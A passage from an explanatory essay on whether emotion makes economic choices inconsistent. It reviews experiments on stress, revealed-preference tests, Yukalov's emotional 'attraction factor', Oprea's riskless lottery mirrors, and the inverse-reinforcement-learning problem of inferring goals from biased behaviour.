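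The evidence that feelings help is weaker than it looks in the table. The online experiment with 534 people gave a clear result, but the pictures may have helped people remember their earlier choices. To test this, Lee and colleagues showed a third laboratory group both names and pictures. That group made 1.2 cycles, about as many as the group that saw only names, even though it had the pictures to help it remember. The experiments that did not depend on comparing pictures with names gave borderline results. The effects of colour, trust in feelings and the ten-digit code all had p-values of 0.04 or 0.05, and the ten-digit code experiment had only 40 students.

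Feelings may also reduce slips by widening the gaps between the options' values, even if people's judgement is as noisy as before. Under the logit rule, doubling all the gaps has the same effect on the chance of a slip as halving the noise. A colour photograph, for example, may make an appealing gadget more appealing and a dull one duller. Lee and colleagues checked that the average ranking of the gadgets did not differ between conditions, but the gaps can widen without changing the order.

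The same ambiguity affects their analysis of all 939 participants together. Thirty other students rated how exciting and how useful each gadget was, and gadgets that were more exciting than useful appeared in fewer cycles. But a gadget that a person strongly likes or dislikes rarely appears in cycles anyway, because cycles arise mostly among gadgets the person likes about equally.

Lee and colleagues limit their claim to quick reactions of liking and disliking and warn against extending it to strong emotions. Within those limits, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) reached a similar result in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*. In five experiments, people who deliberated about their preferences were less consistent than people who did not. They argued that deliberation leads people to weigh the same information differently from one occasion to the next, especially when the information is complex.

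Lee and colleagues also cited experiments by Dijksterhuis in which people chose better cars after a distraction than after careful thought. However, *On making the right choice*, a meta-analysis with a large replication, found no reliable support for the idea that a brief distraction improves decisions. This removes one reason to expect feelings to make people consistent. It does not contradict the gadget experiments, because the failed claim was about the quality of choices, not their consistency.

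### Why thinking about money makes people waver

No independent team seems to have repeated those five experiments. The closest follow-up, *Money, Time, and the Stability of Consumer Preferences* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2015), was by a group that included two of the same researchers. It proposed that people think analytically about money and more emotionally about time, so prices should make their choices less consistent. The researchers again counted cycles over all pairs of nine or ten products. Random choices would produce an average of 21 cycles with nine products and 30 with ten.

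| Products | People | Neither | Time or experience | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 166 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Software | 78 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Holiday resorts | 135 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Holiday resorts, repeated | 125 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| T-shirts | 174 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

In the first four rows, people in the money column compared products that differed in price, and those in the time column compared products that differed in duration, such as flights. For the T-shirts, the researchers told one group to consider how each shirt would feel to wear and another to consider its cost.

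Thinking about money added noise, roughly doubling the number of cycles in most of these experiments. But thinking about time or experience, a more emotional approach, did not make people significantly more consistent than the control group in any of them. These results give weaker support than the 2009 experiments to the idea that feelings make choices more consistent.

After one of the holiday experiments, participants imagined drawing a jelly bean from one of two bowls, with a prize for a red one. The smaller bowl held 1 red bean out of 12, a chance of 8.3%, and the larger held 6 out of 86, a chance of 7.0%. People who go by feeling tend to like the bowl with more red beans. Only 20% of those who had compared prices chose the larger bowl, against 40% of those who had compared durations and 47% of the control group. The people who had compared prices had also just contradicted themselves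 more often about holidays, so careful analysis can make a person more accurate on a question with a correct answer but less consistent on a matter of taste.

In the last two experiments, the researchers looked for the source of the inconsistency. A buyer can count a high price against a product because of the expense or in its favor as a sign of quality, and may switch between these readings from one pair of products to the next. In the final experiment, 192 people chose between digital cameras. Those who saw no prices made 3.5 cycles, and those who saw prices made 9.8. People told to read a higher price only as a sign of better quality made 4.2, those told to think only of the money they would no longer have for other things made 6.0, and those who had to keep both meanings in mind made 9.7.

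This result has a possible explanation that does not involve emotion. A shorter flight is nearly always better, but a price can count for or against a product, so duration may produce more consistent choices because it is less ambiguous. More direct evidence about feelings comes from an experiment with 192 students in Singapore. Students who had been thinking about money reported relying more on logic, and those who relied more on logic made more cycles in their choices. But the main difference in that experiment was no longer significant when the researchers included three students they had excluded for finishing unusually fast.

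### Testing consistency with budgets

Economists often measure consistency by asking people to divide a budget, which requires a different test. For example, someone might spend 10 pounds on fruit on two occasions, at different prices.

| Occasion | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Chosen basket | Cost of the other occasion's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas (£10) | £8 |
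| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas (£10) | £8 |

Suppose someone buys one basket of goods on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, and each day the other basket would have been two pounds cheaper. Monday's purchase implies that they prefer Monday's basket, and Tuesday's implies the opposite, so no stable ranking can produce both. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including ones that run through a chain of several choices. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that choices that satisfy GARP could all come from someone maximising a single well-behaved utility function.

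Researchers usually grade violations with an efficiency score, which measures how far budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. In the fruit example, a budget of 8 pounds would leave nothing over after buying the other basket, so the score is 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

A person with a strong and stable bias can also score 1. For example, a person may have to choose between putting money in a blue account or a red one, which are equally likely to pay out but offer different returns. Someone who always puts everything in the blue account satisfies GARP perfectly, even though they give up money whenever the red one offers more. The test detects scattered choices and shifting preferences, but not a fear or a liking that affects every choice in the same way.

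Economists at Tilburg University used this kind of task to test whether physical stress makes choices less consistent. They had 56 students hold a hand in water at about 4°C for up to 90 seconds, while 44 others used lukewarm water. Twenty minutes later, cortisol, a stress hormone, had risen by nearly half in the cold-water group. All the students then made fifty decisions about dividing money between two accounts, each with a 50% chance of paying out. The average efficiency score was 0.95 in the cold-water group and 0.94 in the lukewarm-water group. Simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.64, so the task could expose erratic choices.

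Stress hormones rise and fall at different speeds, so the economists ran a second experiment in which 104 students made their decisions straight after the water. The stressed students were somewhat more consistent over the first twenty decisions, but the difference then disappeared. Neither experiment showed any sign that stress made choices less consistent. However, with groups of about fifty, both could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a small loss of consistency.

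The result was the same for social stress. In *The effects of acute and chronic stress on choice consistency*, Nitsch, Sellitto and Kalenscher (2021) had 144 people choose between foods before, immediately after and some time after either a stressful social task or a matched control task. They found strong evidence that the stressful task did not affect consistency. People who reported long-lasting stress in their lives chose less consistently, but this finding was exploratory and correlational, so the stress may not have caused the inconsistency.

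People also remain surprisingly consistent when they are drunk or tired. In one field study of people who had been drinking, those with high blood alcohol satisfied GARP as well as sober people did. The researchers did not decide who drank, however, so the heavy drinkers may have differed from the others in ways that matter. Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2017) tested sleepiness by having people make choices at times of day that did or did not suit their body clocks. People tested at unsuitable times were as consistent as the others but took more risks. This is a bias by the definitions used here, because preferences shifted with no added scatter.

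Drichoutis and Nayga (2020) gave people a memory task similar to the ten-digit code in the gadget experiment. The task made them worse at reasoning problems but did not change how consistent their choices were with GARP. This is evidence against the claim that people choose less consistently when their minds are busy, and against the 2009 finding that they choose more consistently.

### Pooling choices across changing states

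All these experiments tested people within one state, either stressed or calm, but someone might be consistent in each state and still want different things in each. Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025), in *No effect of glucocorticoid and noradrenergic activity on consistency in prosocial choice*, give the example of a person who is selfish when calm and generous when cortisol peaks. The choices made in each state would satisfy GARP, but the combined set would not.

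They looked for such a shift by giving 129 people pills containing hydrocortisone (a form of cortisol), yohimbine (a drug that raises noradrenaline, another stress hormone), both, or neither. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received what. Each person made 160 decisions about how to split a sum of 5 to 20 euros with their best friend or a stranger. The price of giving varied, so a euro given up might bring the other person a full euro or only a third of one. Participants made a quarter of the decisions before taking the pills and the rest at three points over the next three hours. The researchers calculated each person's efficiency score from all 160 decisions.

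The drugs did not change how much people gave or how consistently they gave. The data favoured a model without a drug effect by about 4 to 1 for generosity and about 7.5 to 1 for consistency. This contradicts earlier work from the same laboratory, in which hydrocortisone made people more generous to those close to them. Lüpken and colleagues suggest that their more complicated task, with its changing prices, may have hidden the effect.

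The experiment tests the effects of stress hormones well, but not those of emotion. Participants on yohimbine reported more stress than those on hydrocortisone or placebo an hour after taking the pills, but their positive and negative moods hardly differed from those of the other groups. A person can have high cortisol without being frightened or upset, so the result does not show how someone would share money while angry at a friend.

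Consistency scores are also unreliable. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) found that a person's score on one measure of consistency is a weak guide to their score on another, or on the same measure at a later date. They argue that this matters less when researchers compare randomly assigned groups, since the errors fall equally on both. This protects against finding a false difference between groups, but an unreliable score still adds scatter that can hide a small real one.

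### Separating a shift in risk taking from added noise

Consistency scores don't show the direction in which stress changes people's choices. Studies of direction have the reverse problem, because random errors can look like a change in taste. Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, offered people twenty choices between a safer coin toss and a riskier one. A person who cares only about the average payment should take the safer toss in 7 of the 20. If this person picks the wrong option 10% of the time, the expected number of safe choices is 7 × 0.9 + 13 × 0.1 = 7.6, which looks slightly more cautious. Someone who prefers the safer toss in 18 of the choices would, with the same error rate, choose it 16.4 times on average and look bolder. If stress made people err more often, it would seem to change their attitude to risk even if that attitude stayed the same.

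Parslow and Rose therefore measured errors separately. They arranged the choices in two lists of ten. In one list, the safer toss always paid 30 or 50 tokens, and the riskier toss paid either 5 tokens or a larger prize that rose from 60 to 220 down the list. Each choice appeared on its own screen, in random order. Someone who prefers more money to less and accepts the riskier toss when the prize is 100 should also accept it when the prize is 120, whatever their attitude to risk. Choosing the safer toss at the higher prize is therefore an error.

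Half of the 194 participants, mostly students of economics or business at the University of Amsterdam, took a standard social stress test. They gave a two-minute speech, as in a job interview, and did mental arithmetic aloud in front of cameras and two panel members in white coats. The others read a text aloud and counted. The stress test raised participants' cortisol, and they also reported feeling worse, so this experiment manipulated emotion more directly than the hormone pills did.

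| Measure | No stress | Stress | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choices out of 20 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 0.30 |
| Returns to the safer toss (10 at most) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| Estimated curvature of utility (1 means no risk aversion) | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Estimated size of error in comparing the options | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The last two rows come from a model that estimates risk attitude and noise together and places the noise in the comparison of expected utilities. The groups' utility curvature differs little, with a 50% chance of 100 tokens worth an estimated 21 certain tokens to the unstressed group and 19 to the stressed group. Both measures of noise are slightly lower under stress. Parslow and Rose had predicted more noise, but the data were 13 times as likely if stress had no effect on the number of errors as if it increased them. A second error model, which uses ratios of utilities,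 gave similar results.

In this experiment, people who did better on a four-question reasoning test made fewer errors. Each additional correct answer went with 0.35 fewer returns to the safer toss, whether or not the person was stressed. Emotional strain made no detectable difference to the number of errors.

### Stress, fear and the direction of choice

Parslow and Rose list 16 earlier experiments with similar methods, and their results disagree. Eight found that stress increased risk taking in at least some participants or conditions, and six found that it increased caution. All but one of the 16 also had some group or condition in which stress made no significant difference. Parslow and Rose attribute the disagreement to small samples and unmeasured errors. The first explanation is plausible, since several of the experiments had fewer than 50 participants. The second has less support,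 because their own experiment found no increase in errors that could have produced a false shift in risk taking. They suggest that the earlier tasks may have caused more errors because they were more complicated, with probabilities as well as payments changing.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Bendahan, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, offered lotteries to 352 people, the largest sample in the list. They found more risk taking immediately after the stressful task, but no effect 20 or 45 minutes after it began. Parslow and Rose gave their participants the choices about 35 minutes after the task began, when cortisol should be near its peak. Their null result is therefore consistent with a brief increase in risk taking that had already passed.

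Averages can also hide changes in individual choices if stress makes some people bolder and others more cautious. In an unplanned analysis by Parslow and Rose, women made more safe choices under stress and men did not. The evidence for women was weak, since their estimated risk attitude did not differ significantly between the groups.

Specific emotions shift choices in a clearer direction than stress does. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported in 2001 that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and preferred safe options, while angry people judged risks optimistically and preferred risky options. Both emotions are unpleasant and arousing, so if arousal only added noise, they should have the same effect. To explain the opposite shifts, a theory must include how each emotion changes the way people see the options, as Lerner and her colleagues argued in their 2015 review.

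The experiments on stress do not support the idea that emotion makes choices less consistent, but they do not rule it out for emotions in general. Putting a hand in cold water, giving an awkward speech and taking a pill are mild, brief and unrelated to the decision. Researchers cannot ethically induce panic or grief in the laboratory, and people in such states may well choose more erratically. The experiments also provide little evidence about integral feelings, which the decision itself arouses.

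### Gut feelings and bodily signals

Gut feelings arise from the options themselves, and one influential theory treats them as information. In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that the body learns to react to options that have turned out badly in the past, and that this reaction steers people away from those options before they can explain why. If he is right, a hunch summarizes experience and should improve choices, whereas noise makes them worse on average.

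Damasio and his colleagues, led by Antoine Bechara, tested the hypothesis with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which participants draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay 100 dollars a card but carry heavy penalties, for a net loss of 250 dollars every ten cards. The other two pay only 50 dollars a card but produce a net gain of 250 dollars every ten cards. Healthy people gradually move to the better decks. In an experiment published in 1997, they began to avoid the bad decks, and their palms began to sweat when they were about to draw from one, before they could say what was wrong with those decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that links emotion to decisions, didn't sweat before choosing and kept drawing from the bad decks.

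Critics offered simpler explanations. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked participants more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could usually also say which decks were better, so the hunch need not come before the knowledge. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks look better at first because the heavy losses come later, so the patients might have been slow to abandon an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses appeared early, patients with the same kind of damage performed normally. People may also sweat before choosing from a bad deck because larger sums are at stake, whether or not the sweating guides their choice.

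Emotional reactions can also lead to worse choices. Lee and colleagues cite an investment experiment by Baba Shiv and others in which people with damage to brain regions involved in emotion earned more than healthy people, because recent gains and losses affected them less. Reacting to a loss helps in the card game, where players can learn about the deck from it, but not when each result is independent of the last. The reaction is a bias in the second case, but it does not behave like random error in either.

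A consistency test would not measure this benefit either. A healthy player who starts with the bad decks and moves to the good ones reverses an earlier preference, so GARP or a count of reversals would rate that player as less consistent than a patient who stays with the bad decks throughout.

The best-known study of bodily signals outside the laboratory tested financial traders. Narayanan Kandasamy, John Coates and colleagues reported in 2016 that 18 male traders at a London hedge fund were better than 48 other men at counting their own heartbeats without feeling for a pulse. Traders who scored higher had made more money and lasted longer in the business. The study was small and could not show whether awareness of the body had made the traders successful.

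Later research also cast doubt on what the heartbeat score measures. In 2018, Olivier Desmedt and colleagues showed that scores fell sharply when they told people to report only the beats they had felt. Much of an ordinary score therefore comes from guessing one's heart rate and multiplying it by the elapsed time. People who are good with numbers, as traders usually are, can do this without feeling their heartbeat.

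## Can the rational and emotional parts be told apart from choices?

Yukalov's 2022 paper lists skin resistance, heart rate, blood pressure and facial expressions as ways to gauge how strongly someone feels, but he studies how much feelings influence decisions. He works this out from the choices themselves rather than from bodily evidence, by splitting the choice probability p into a utility factor f and an attraction factor q.

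### One observed share and two unknown parts

If f and q are both free, p can always be split into them, because q is p − f. In the experiment with 91 pairs of lotteries, researchers observed 91 shares, but the formula has 182 unknowns, an f and a q for each pair, so no set of answers could contradict it.

The rule for f therefore determines how much is left over for emotion. Yukalov mostly calculates f from average payments, but he also allows using the value that prospect theory gives an option. The table applies four rules to the 82% of people who took the certain 2,400 pounds. The last three use the invented decision weights from the earlier example, which value the gamble at 2,252.5 pounds.

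| How f is calculated | f for the certain sum | Left over for emotion (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Luce ratio of average payments | 50% | +32 points |
| Luce ratio of weighted values | 52% | +30 points |
| Logit rule on weighted values, μ = 100 pounds | 81% | +1 point |
| Logit rule on weighted values, μ = 20 pounds | 99.9% | −18 points |

All four rows reproduce the 82% exactly. In the third row emotion has almost no effect, and in the last it makes people less likely to choose the certain sum.

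Yukalov and his colleagues have used three rules to limit q.

| Rule for q | What it excludes, once f is fixed |
|---|---|
| Sign rule: q is positive for the lottery with the higher quality | A share below f for that lottery |
| Quarter law: q is about 0.25 in size | Average shares much nearer to f, or much further from it, than 25 points |
| Fitted formula: q is the smaller utility factor times an S-shaped function of the difference in U | Any q when U is the same for both lotteries, and any q larger than the smaller utility factor |

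If f is free as well, these rules exclude very little, because a researcher can usually adjust f until q has the required sign and size. With f fixed, the rules make the theory testable. They still don't justify calling q emotion, because the same tests would apply to anything that moves people away from f.

### Ten pounds or nine

Suppose someone can have either 10 pounds or 9 pounds for certain. The Luce ratio gives the 10 pounds a utility factor of 10/19, or 0.526. Nearly everyone will take the 10 pounds, so q, the emotional part, is about 0.47, close to its maximum. Yet "take the larger sum" is an explicit rule, so by Yukalov's definition this choice is purely rational. The quarter law also fails here, because it predicts that only 78% of people will take the 10 pounds, which have the higher quality (300 against 270).

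*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this case. In some tasks, people chose between two fixed sums that differed by a dollar or less, and they had to work out at least one of the sums from a formula such as 50% × $30. Before choosing, they wrote down what each option would pay. Those who got both right chose the larger sum 97% of the time. For these amounts, the quarter law predicts between 76% and 85%.

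The supposed emotion, q, also grows as the choice becomes more trivial. If the alternative to 10 pounds is 1 pound, f is 0.91 and q can be at most 0.09. If the alternative is 9.90 pounds, f is 0.503 and q is almost 0.50. But people don't feel five times as strongly about a ten-pence difference as about a nine-pound one. q is larger in the second case because the Luce ratio treats 10 and 9.90 as nearly tied, and q makes up the difference between that ratio and people's actual choices.

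Raising Yukalov's β above zero can repair this. With β at 4.5 per pound, the odds of taking the 10 pounds become (10/9) × exp(4.5), or about 100 to 1, so f is 0.99 and q is close to zero. But in the choice between the certain 2,400 and the gamble worth 2,409 on average, the same β puts the odds in favour of the gamble at more than 10¹⁷ to 1. This makes f for the certain sum effectively zero, so all 82 points have to be attributed to emotion.

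One could instead measure each payment relative to the average of the two options. The β that gives 99% for 10 pounds against 9 then gives the certain 2,400 a utility factor of 46% and a q of 36 points. This result is sensible, but it requires a fitted parameter and an extra assumption about scale, and 36 points is further from 25 than the original 32.

If β could vary from one problem to the next, the original difficulty would return, because whenever the share choosing the better option exceeds that option's Luce ratio, some positive β reproduces the share exactly with q = 0.

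### Lotteries with the risk taken out

Feelings about risk, such as dread of ending up with nothing, are the most natural candidates for q. If so, q should vanish when an experimenter keeps the arithmetic of a lottery but removes the risk. The economist Ryan Oprea tested this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), which described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. For example, 90 boxes might contain $25 each and 10 might be empty. In the lottery version, the participant receives the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "mirror" version, the participant receives the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain.

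The main experiment had 184 online participants. They valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors by choosing, row by row, between the boxes and a fixed sum that rose in steps of a dollar. In the two tasks that tested loss aversion, the choice was instead between a fixed payment of zero and boxes with both gains and losses. One person in five received the result of a randomly chosen row. Anyone who values a mirror at more or less than its average gives up money, whatever their taste for risk.

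People made the same mistakes about mirrors as they usually make about lotteries. They overvalued a 10% share of $25 and undervalued a 90% share, and did the reverse with losses. This pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong, although the mirrors carried no risk of a loss. People who departed furthest from the average in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. If risk were the cause, all participants should have shown the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did.

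Oprea attributes the pattern to complexity, arguing that valuing many boxes takes effort, so people approximate. The pattern was stronger in people who decided quickly, answered repeated tasks inconsistently, or did badly on a reasoning test. It was weaker among students playing for five times the money, and in that group the mirrors also resembled the lotteries less (82% for the main pattern and 54% for loss aversion).

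Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu objected that many participants had not understood the task. Simonsohn summarised their case on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of participants made at least one mistake in the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, came from 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

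Careless answers alone could also produce the pattern. Someone who picks a row at random will, on average, value everything near the middle of the list, at perhaps $12, which is too much for a share worth $2.50 and too little for one worth $22.50. People who answer carelessly in one part of the experiment probably do so in the other, which would account for the correlation.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train people, who made fewer errors as they went along. He also showed that the result for the error-free quarter depends on using the median. That group's average valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct values in the usual direction in all ten tasks that test for the pattern, and their mistakes with mirrors were still correlated with their valuations of lotteries. But a few careless answers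 move an average much more than a median, so this reply does not rule out carelessness.

Peter Wakker, an expert on prospect theory, accepted the basic finding but not the conclusion that complexity replaces the theory. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he points out that Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general facts about perception, such as people's weak response to changes far from a reference point, and never thought that such distortions were rational or occurred only under risk.

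### The same tasks without the confusion

Bernheim and colleagues tested whether people had mistaken the riskless tasks for lotteries. They replaced the lists with choices between two options, so that random answers would not favor either one. In the risky version, people chose between a fixed sum and a chance of winning $30. In the riskless version, they chose between the fixed sum and the same percentage of $30, paid for certain. The fixed sum was a dollar more than the alternative's average payoff in half the tasks and a dollar less in the other half, so a person who chose by average payoff would take it 50% of the time.

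| Conditions | Took the fixed sum, risky version | Took the fixed sum, riskless version |
|---|---|---|
| People described the options after making all their choices | 76% | 64% |
| People described the options just before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| The same, riskless options wrongly described as risky | – | 71% |
| The same, riskless options not described as risky | – | 53% |
| Oprea's way of presenting the tasks | 78% | 60% |
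| Oprea's way, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's way, people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

The lean towards the fixed sum stays strong throughout the table in the risky version, but it nearly disappears in the riskless version once people understand that there is no risk. If inattention caused both patterns, as Oprea suggested, people who made no comprehension errors should also have leaned less in the risky version, but they leaned slightly more.

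The table can be read as a measurement of q, since the Luce ratio for the fixed sum averages about one half in these tasks. In the first row, q is 26 points with risk and 14 points without it, so about half of what Yukalov's method would attribute to emotion appears in choices that involve no risk. In the second row, q is 24 points with risk and 5 without it. The method therefore counts some misunderstanding of the task as emotion, and how much depends on how well the experimenter explains the task.

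However, most of the lean in the second row does depend on risk, so Yukalov's interpretation remains possible. In a further experiment, 82% of people said they had made calculations in the riskless tasks, but only 48% said so for the risky ones. Evidently, many people chose between lotteries by some criterion other than arithmetic. This might be a gut feeling or ordinary risk aversion, and the shares do not show which.

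Subtracting the lean in riskless choices from the lean in risky ones would not isolate emotion either. Risk also makes problems harder to think through, and the subtraction would count that difficulty as emotion. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa gave people a bidding problem in two versions that required the same calculations. People were much less likely to find the best bid when the value of the firm for sale was uncertain than when they bid on a high-value and a low-value firm separately.

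Even the small lean that remains in the riskless tasks has a partly emotional explanation. People who had described the options correctly but still took the smaller sum chose the plainly stated amount over the one they had to calculate 68% of the time. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that they distrusted their own arithmetic. Yukalov might fairly call this unease an emotion, but it concerns the arithmetic, not the danger of losing.

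### Goals and mistakes from the same behaviour

AI researchers face a more general form of the problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what a person wants from what they do, so that it can act on their behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a program could do this without knowing how rational the person is.

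They assume a program that already has full information about what the person would do in every situation and what each action leads to. From this, the program must recover a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1, and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and slips. A reward function and a planner are compatible with the person if together they produce the observed behaviour.

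Every possible reward function then has a compatible planner. The simplest one ignores the reward function and always returns the observed behaviour. Similarly, in q = p − f, there is a q that fits any f. Someone who takes the certain 2,400 pounds could be any of the people in this table.

| What the person wants | How the person turns wants into choices |
|---|---|
| As much money as possible on average | Mostly well, but with too much fear of getting nothing |
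| As little money as possible on average | By doing the reverse of what the planner above would do |
| Exactly the options they take | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the options they take | By always picking what they want least |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit |

Only the first row resembles an account a sensible observer would give. People usually rule out absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that the principle does not help here.

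Running a planner on a compatible reward function produces the behaviour, so a description of the pair can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. But a few lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into any of the last three rows of the table, so those rows are about as simple as an explanation can be. The second row differs from the first by only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish what people want from the exact opposite.

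A realistic account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must also record the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument holds only for a "reasonable" programming language, in which the conversions take only a few lines, because a contrived language could use a single symbol for the realistic account. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are nearly as simple as possible, but they only conjecture that the realistic one is not. They support the conjecture by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 what a rational person would do in the Allais problem, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds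 after hearing an argument for the other side.

One objection is that people infer each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observing behaviour cannot supply them. Another objection is that many apparent biases may be the best use of limited thinking time, which would tie the planner to a standard of efficiency. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult to work out in practice and assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

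Yukalov's rules for f amount to such an assumption, namely that people want a high average payment and act on this want in proportion to the Luce ratio. A theorist has to assume something of this kind. But a researcher who assumes what people want before looking at their choices cannot use those choices to find out how much of them is due to emotion.

### Treating a lean as random error

In inverse reinforcement learning, the most common normative assumption is that people choose by the logit rule. The program then attributes every departure from the best option to errors that are equally likely to favour either side. This works poorly when the errors mostly favour one side.

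A model that combines expected utility with the logit rule can mistake strong preferences for near-indifference. For Kahneman and Tversky's two problems, it must predict that the same share of people choose the 2,400 pounds, although the observed shares were 82% and 17%. If equally many people answer each problem, the best single prediction is 49.5%, which wrongly implies that people barely care which option they get. More answers would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

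Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues in which people who repeat the same mistake, such as giving in to a nearby temptation, mislead a program that assumes errors are random. In 2021, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person's errors as random gave much worse results than modelling the bias correctly, and sometimes worse results than ignoring the behaviour. They also found that when the program knows a person's bias, that person can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational person, because the mistakes also carry information.

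The bias is hard to learn. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn from data how a person plans. They either started the program close to a model of rational planning with random errors or first showed it some tasks in which the person's goals were known. Learning the planner could give better inferences about the person's goals than assuming the wrong bias, but the approximations needed to make the planner learnable lost more accuracy than the learning gained.

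These results support Yukalov's theory over the view that departures from rational choice are purely random, since his q can represent a consistent tendency in one direction. They also suggest that a program using his theory to infer people's goals would need to know q in advance, and the quarter law gives only a rough average size for it.

### Evidence from outside the choice

Researchers can make progress by adding information that does not come from p, most directly by measuring feeling separately. If q is emotion, people who report or physically show a stronger reaction to an option should depart further from f. Their reactions should also predict new choices, as the ratings of wins and losses did in the experiment by Charpentier and her colleagues. The dominated option would serve as a check, since a choice between 10 pounds and 9 should produce a large q without a strong reaction.

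Self-reports can be misread, however. Bernheim and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each choice, a question that other economists have used to detect poor decisions. When asked why their confidence was low, people gave the riskiness of the chosen option as the top reason in 50% of the risky choices, and reasons that implied a poorly made decision in only 22%. Answers about fear or excitement could be misread in the same way.

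Experiments that change people's emotions can test whether emotion adds to the probability of a choice, as f + q assumes. Suppose a frightening film raises the share of people choosing a safe option from 50% to 60% without changing f. If emotion adds to the probability, the same film should raise an 80% share to 90%. If emotion instead multiplies the option's weight by 1.5, the 80% share should rise to only 86%. The experiment would measure only the change in q, not its original size, and it would fail if the film also altered how people calculate. The stress experiments described earlier did not make this comparison.

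Response times provide another way to check f. In an accumulation model, people take longest to choose between options that are nearly equal in value. The Luce ratio treats 10 pounds and 9 pounds as nearly equal, so it would predict slow choices if f measured the strength of the evidence. If people answer at once, the evidence is strong and f is too low. Researchers could apply the same test to the certain 2,400 pounds. If people chose quickly and almost unanimously, there would be less to explain with a separate emotional term.

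Repeated choices separate wavering from disagreement, but they still give only a p for each person. They become more useful if the same person also answers riskless questions, where the better option is known. A researcher could use those answers to estimate β, how sharply the person responds to value, and apply it to the lotteries, so that the lottery choices no longer have to determine both f and q. This assumes that people respond to value equally sharply in both kinds of question. In Bernheim and colleagues' data, whether someone took the larger sum in a riskless task barely predicted whether they took the higher average in the matching lottery. The correlation was 0.15, and it fell to 0.08 when people had to describe the options before choosing. Those figures compare single answers, which are noisier than the averages over 12 tasks behind Oprea's 0.62, so a fair test would need many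 more questions per person.
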